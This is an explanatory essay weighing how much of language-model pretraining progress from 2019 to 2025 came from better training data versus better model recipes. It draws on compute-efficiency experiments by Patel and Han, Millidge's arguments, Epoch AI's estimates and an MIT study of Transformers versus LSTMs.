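In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new text, so the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. The data's size and quality also aren't fixed before training begins, as they would have to be for a simple comparison of quality and quantity. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained two copies of a model with the same number of generated tokens and the same compute, but divided the data differently among environments, tasks and attempts. The two copies' success rates differed by 14 percentage points.

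The number of distinct tasks and settings is a better measure of quantity, and the reliability of the tests is part of quality. But a task's usefulness also depends on what the model can currently do. A task that the model solves in a tenth of its attempts is useful for training until the model solves it every time, after which the model learns nothing more from it. A selection of the best tasks made at the start of training will therefore go out of date as the model improves, and the developer will need harder tasks.

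## How much pretraining progress has come from better data

The historical version of the claim about data quality is that language models have improved in recent years mainly because developers trained them on better text. Over the same years, developers also used far more compute and changed the design of their models, so researchers testing the claim have to separate the effects of changes that usually happened together.

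### Measuring a gain in compute

Researchers compare such causes in a common unit, the compute-efficiency gain:

gain = (compute the old method needs for a given result)/(compute the new method needs for the same result)

If an old method reaches some score with 10^19 operations and a new one reaches it with 10^18, the gain is tenfold. To measure the gain, a team trains models at several compute budgets with each method, plots scores against compute, and reads the horizontal distance between the two curves.

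Independent gains multiply, so a twofold gain followed by a threefold gain makes a sixfold gain. Researchers therefore compare the logarithms of the gains to divide the credit between them. The measured gain is also very sensitive to small differences in score where the curve of score against compute is nearly flat. If ten times the compute adds only three points to a score, a three-point lead counts as a tenfold gain, and a one-point lead, which could easily be noise, counts as a 2.2-fold gain.

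### Seven model recipes and seven corpora

In September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han published an experiment that varied data and model design separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one open model recipe, which covers the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the learning-rate schedule and similar settings. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2.

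The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough upvotes on Reddit. The last was UltraFineWeb, selected from a far larger crawl by a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch with 10^17 to 10^19 operations. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they tried several model sizes to find the best split of the budget between parameters and tokens. Since the training text differed, they compared the models by test scores instead of loss. They used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly of multiple-choice questions.

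At the largest budget, the change of corpus from 2019 to 2025 gave a gain of 12.0 and the change of recipe a gain of 3.7:

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-efficiency gain | Equivalent halvings of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Both, if the gains multiply | 44 | 5.5 |
| Both, measured together | about 15 | 3.9 |

Patel and Han summarise this as 3.24 times more gain from data, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. The difference is smaller on a logarithmic scale, where data accounts for 3.6 of the 5.5 halvings, or about two-thirds.

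### Whether the two gains multiply

The last row of the table comes from their estimate that the 2025 recipe and corpus together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year over the 2019 pair. That compounds to 15 times over six years, a third of 44, so the benefits of a newer recipe and newer data seem to overlap in part.

How much credit data gets depends on whether we count it before or after the recipe. If we count data first, it accounts for a factor of 12 and leaves only a factor of 1.25 for the recipe. If we count the recipe first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7 and leaves about 4 for data. In logarithms, data's share of the joint gain is 92% in the first case and 52%, just over half, in the second.

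Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent, on the strength of a different analysis. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 operations and fitted this formula to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the corpus

The formula explained 88% of the variance, so a good corpus raised the score by roughly the same number of points with any recipe. The remaining 12% came from noise and from particular pairings of corpus and recipe.

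That is good evidence against strong interactions across the grid as a whole, but it is weaker than it sounds. The formula has 13 adjustable numbers for 49 scores, so it would explain about 25% of the variance even if the scores were pure noise. Each combination also had only one run. Finally, additive effects on scores imply multiplicative compute gains only if every combination improves by the same number of points for each tenfold increase in compute. If that number varies, the combined compute gain can fall well short of the product of the separate gains, even when the scores are nearly additive.

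### What counted as data

The gain of 12 came mainly from the choice of training text rather than from the newer corpora being much larger than OpenWebText. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^19 operations is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText had enough text for that in a single pass.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of data quality, because the comparison between corpora combines three changes. Between 2019 and 2025, developers crawled more of the web, got better at extracting the main text from a page, and built better filters.

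Measured data quality also depends on how relevant the data is to the tests. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that mixes 22 sources including GitHub code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which consists of web pages linked from Reddit. Patel and Han suggest that little of the Pile's material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. On a programming test, the Pile would probably have beaten OpenWebText, and the measured progress from better data would have been different.

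Developers may also have tuned the newer corpora to tests like these. Hugging Face chose FineWeb's rules by their effect on benchmark scores, and UltraFineWeb's developers also designed its classifier to improve measured performance. If the developers' benchmarks resembled OLMES, part of the gain of 12 comes from years of selection for that kind of question. Patel and Han acknowledge that other benchmarks, such as coding or problem-solving, would have given very different numbers.

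The figure for recipes also has problems. The 2021 recipe, from the model GPT-NeoX, scored below GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had scored higher at smaller budgets and reached a lower loss on text from FineWeb-Edu. Patel and Han attribute this to noise in the tests. They tuned the learning rate but few other settings, and expect the true uncertainty for recipes to be larger than their error bars.

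### Millidge's argument

The experiment closely follows a proposal by Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025), he objects to dividing progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", meaning whatever compute does not explain. He thinks most of that remainder is better data. To test this, he suggested training an older and a newer recipe on both older and newer data with the same compute.

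Millidge's main example is a comparison between Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025, and Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. He writes that their architectures and training setups are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes this almost entirely to data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people test. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not control for compute or the amount of text, and Millidge acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence.

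He defines high-quality data as data aligned with the tasks people care about, or "cynically: the evals". He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. He guesses that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. His argument is compatible with the objection about tuned corpora, because he thinks developers did aim their data at the tests. In his view this mostly made the models more useful, since the tests cover things people want.

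A rough calculation based on training costs gives data a smaller share. Nanochat, a small open training program, matches GPT-2's results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, against about $43,000 for the original training in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in February 2026, attributes this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), more efficient use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). Excluding hardware leaves a hundredfold gain, and data accounts for 45% of it on a logarithmic scale. The split is a guess by someone who disclaims expertise, but the change of data is much like the one Patel and Han tested, since nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu and GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from Reddit.

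### Epoch AI and the unexplained remainder

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They ran no training experiments. Instead they collected results for 231 published language models and fitted a scaling law with the publication year, Y, added to it:

L = E + A/(N^a × e^(p(Y − Y0))) + B/(D^b × e^(q(Y − Y0)))

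Here Y0 is a starting year, and p and q are fitted constants. Each year has the same effect as increasing parameters and training tokens by some percentage. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Growth in compute contributed more to progress over the same period than these efficiency gains did.

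The formula doesn't separate better data from other improvements. If developers switched to cleaner text and this lowered the loss, the improvement would appear in q, along with every change in architecture that made better use of data. But Ho and colleagues measured perplexity, and Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the approach doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding. Gains from data that mainly helps a model answer questions or write programs would therefore be largely missing from the 22,000 figure.

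Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article that gives its author's view, is closer to Millidge's position. Its best guess is that progress in software, including data and later training, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold gain, which is hard to explain by the modest differences between their architectures. The article offers two explanations, better data and changes in design whose benefit grows with compute, and concludes that both probably matter.

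### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for the second explanation. The MIT team first replaced the components of a small modern Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, one at a time with older versions. Most of the newer components had brought gains of less than 2.

They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. After subtracting the irreducible loss, they found that loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, the Transformer's compute advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one loss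 level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023:

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Estimated gain | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| More training tokens per parameter | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

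The second row refers to the change that followed Chinchilla. Before 2022, many developers relied on an earlier scaling law that recommended larger models and less text. Gundlach and colleagues class the correction as an algorithmic improvement, but in practice developers trained on more data for each parameter, so data quantity also contributed to this progress.

Estimates of algorithmic progress over time can mislead if the benefit of a design grows with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* gives the example of a field that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only builds larger ones. Its efficiency measured against LSTMs keeps rising every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the switch.

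Epoch AI's figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the total of 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues list better data among the possible reasons, but the gap doesn't measure data's contribution, because it could be entirely due to extrapolation error. Their largest LSTM runs used about 100,000 times less compute than the budget in the table, and when they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25%, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

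### Where the studies agree

The MIT results seem to contradict Patel and Han's because the two studies cover different things. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which makes up most of the MIT total, was over by 2019, when Patel and Han's comparison starts. Patel and Han also chose the best model size for every combination, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on C4, so their experiments could not detect an effect of better data.

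The two studies roughly agree on the changes they both tested. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of the Transformer together to their early versions and found that the newer versions had made training only 1.33× more efficient. Patel and Han's figure of 3.7× covers more changes and two more years. Refinements to the Transformer have therefore done little for efficiency in small models, and better data could easily have done more.

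Gundlach and colleagues take their evidence on data from *DataComp-LM*. It reports that most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, at budgets of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. It also reports a tenfold gain for DCLM-baseline. Their revised paper cites Patel and Han as a sign that newer collections such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect. Gundlach and colleagues don't dispute the result, and they call the effect of data at different scales an open area of research.

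### Why small runs may mislead

Patel and Han's largest compute budget was about 50 million times smaller than Mohri and colleagues' estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. Patel and Han warn that their experiment probably understates the value of research on models, because much of that research made large runs possible.

*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (Millidge, 2026) gives examples, including a method called QK norm. In a Transformer, the attention component computes a score for how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. As models grow, these scores can become so large that training turns unstable. QK norm prevents this by rescaling the numbers used to compute the scores. It barely changes the loss of a small model, so it would account for almost none of the progress measured in an experiment like Patel and Han's, but a developer may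 be unable to train a very large model without it.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are another case. Millidge says the largest models that use all their parameters for each token have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion.

The benefit of better data may instead shrink with scale. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, filters lost their advantage once the models were large and had trained for long enough. Patel and Han add that developers now train some models on up to 100 times more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's rule suggests, which makes it harder to rely on a small, strictly filtered corpus.

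Other omissions could make the experiment understate the role of data. It did not include synthetic text or material that companies pay experts to write. Millidge estimated in 2025 that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such material, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. The experiment also covers only pretraining, while Patel and Han think much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

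On this evidence, better data probably contributed more than recipe changes to the efficiency of small models between 2019 and 2025, at least on questions like those in OLMES. Nobody has shown that the same holds for the largest models.

### A measurement at larger scale

Companies have begun to publish figures from much larger runs. OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

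A decisive study would also need to test every model on the same text, but tracking loss on that text over time cannot separate the effect of better data from that of more compute or a better recipe. Separating them requires training the missing combinations, such as a 2026 recipe on 2019 data.

Testing old and new recipes, each with old and new data, would be enough for a first answer. Three runs of each of the four combinations, at 10^23 operations per run, would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations in total, about half of what the Marin project used for its 535-billion-parameter model. Choosing settings would require some additional smaller runs. Repeating the test at several lower budgets would show whether each gain grows or shrinks with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish data on this question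 for algorithms. Similar data would be useful for training text.

The old corpora were large enough for the small runs but would be too small for a large one. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^23 operations needs about 580 billion tokens, or 64 passes over OpenWebText, so the new corpus would give better results partly because it is larger. To separate the effect of quality from that of size, a team could apply the 2019 and 2025 methods of extraction and selection to the same large crawl, changing one method at a time, and take equal amounts of text from each version.

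The choice of tests matters as much as the scale. The team would need to measure loss on several kinds of text that none of the corpora favoured, and to test the models on programming and reasoning problems written after the newest corpus was finished. If the gain from data were still large on those problems, tuning to familiar benchmarks could not be the main reason for it.
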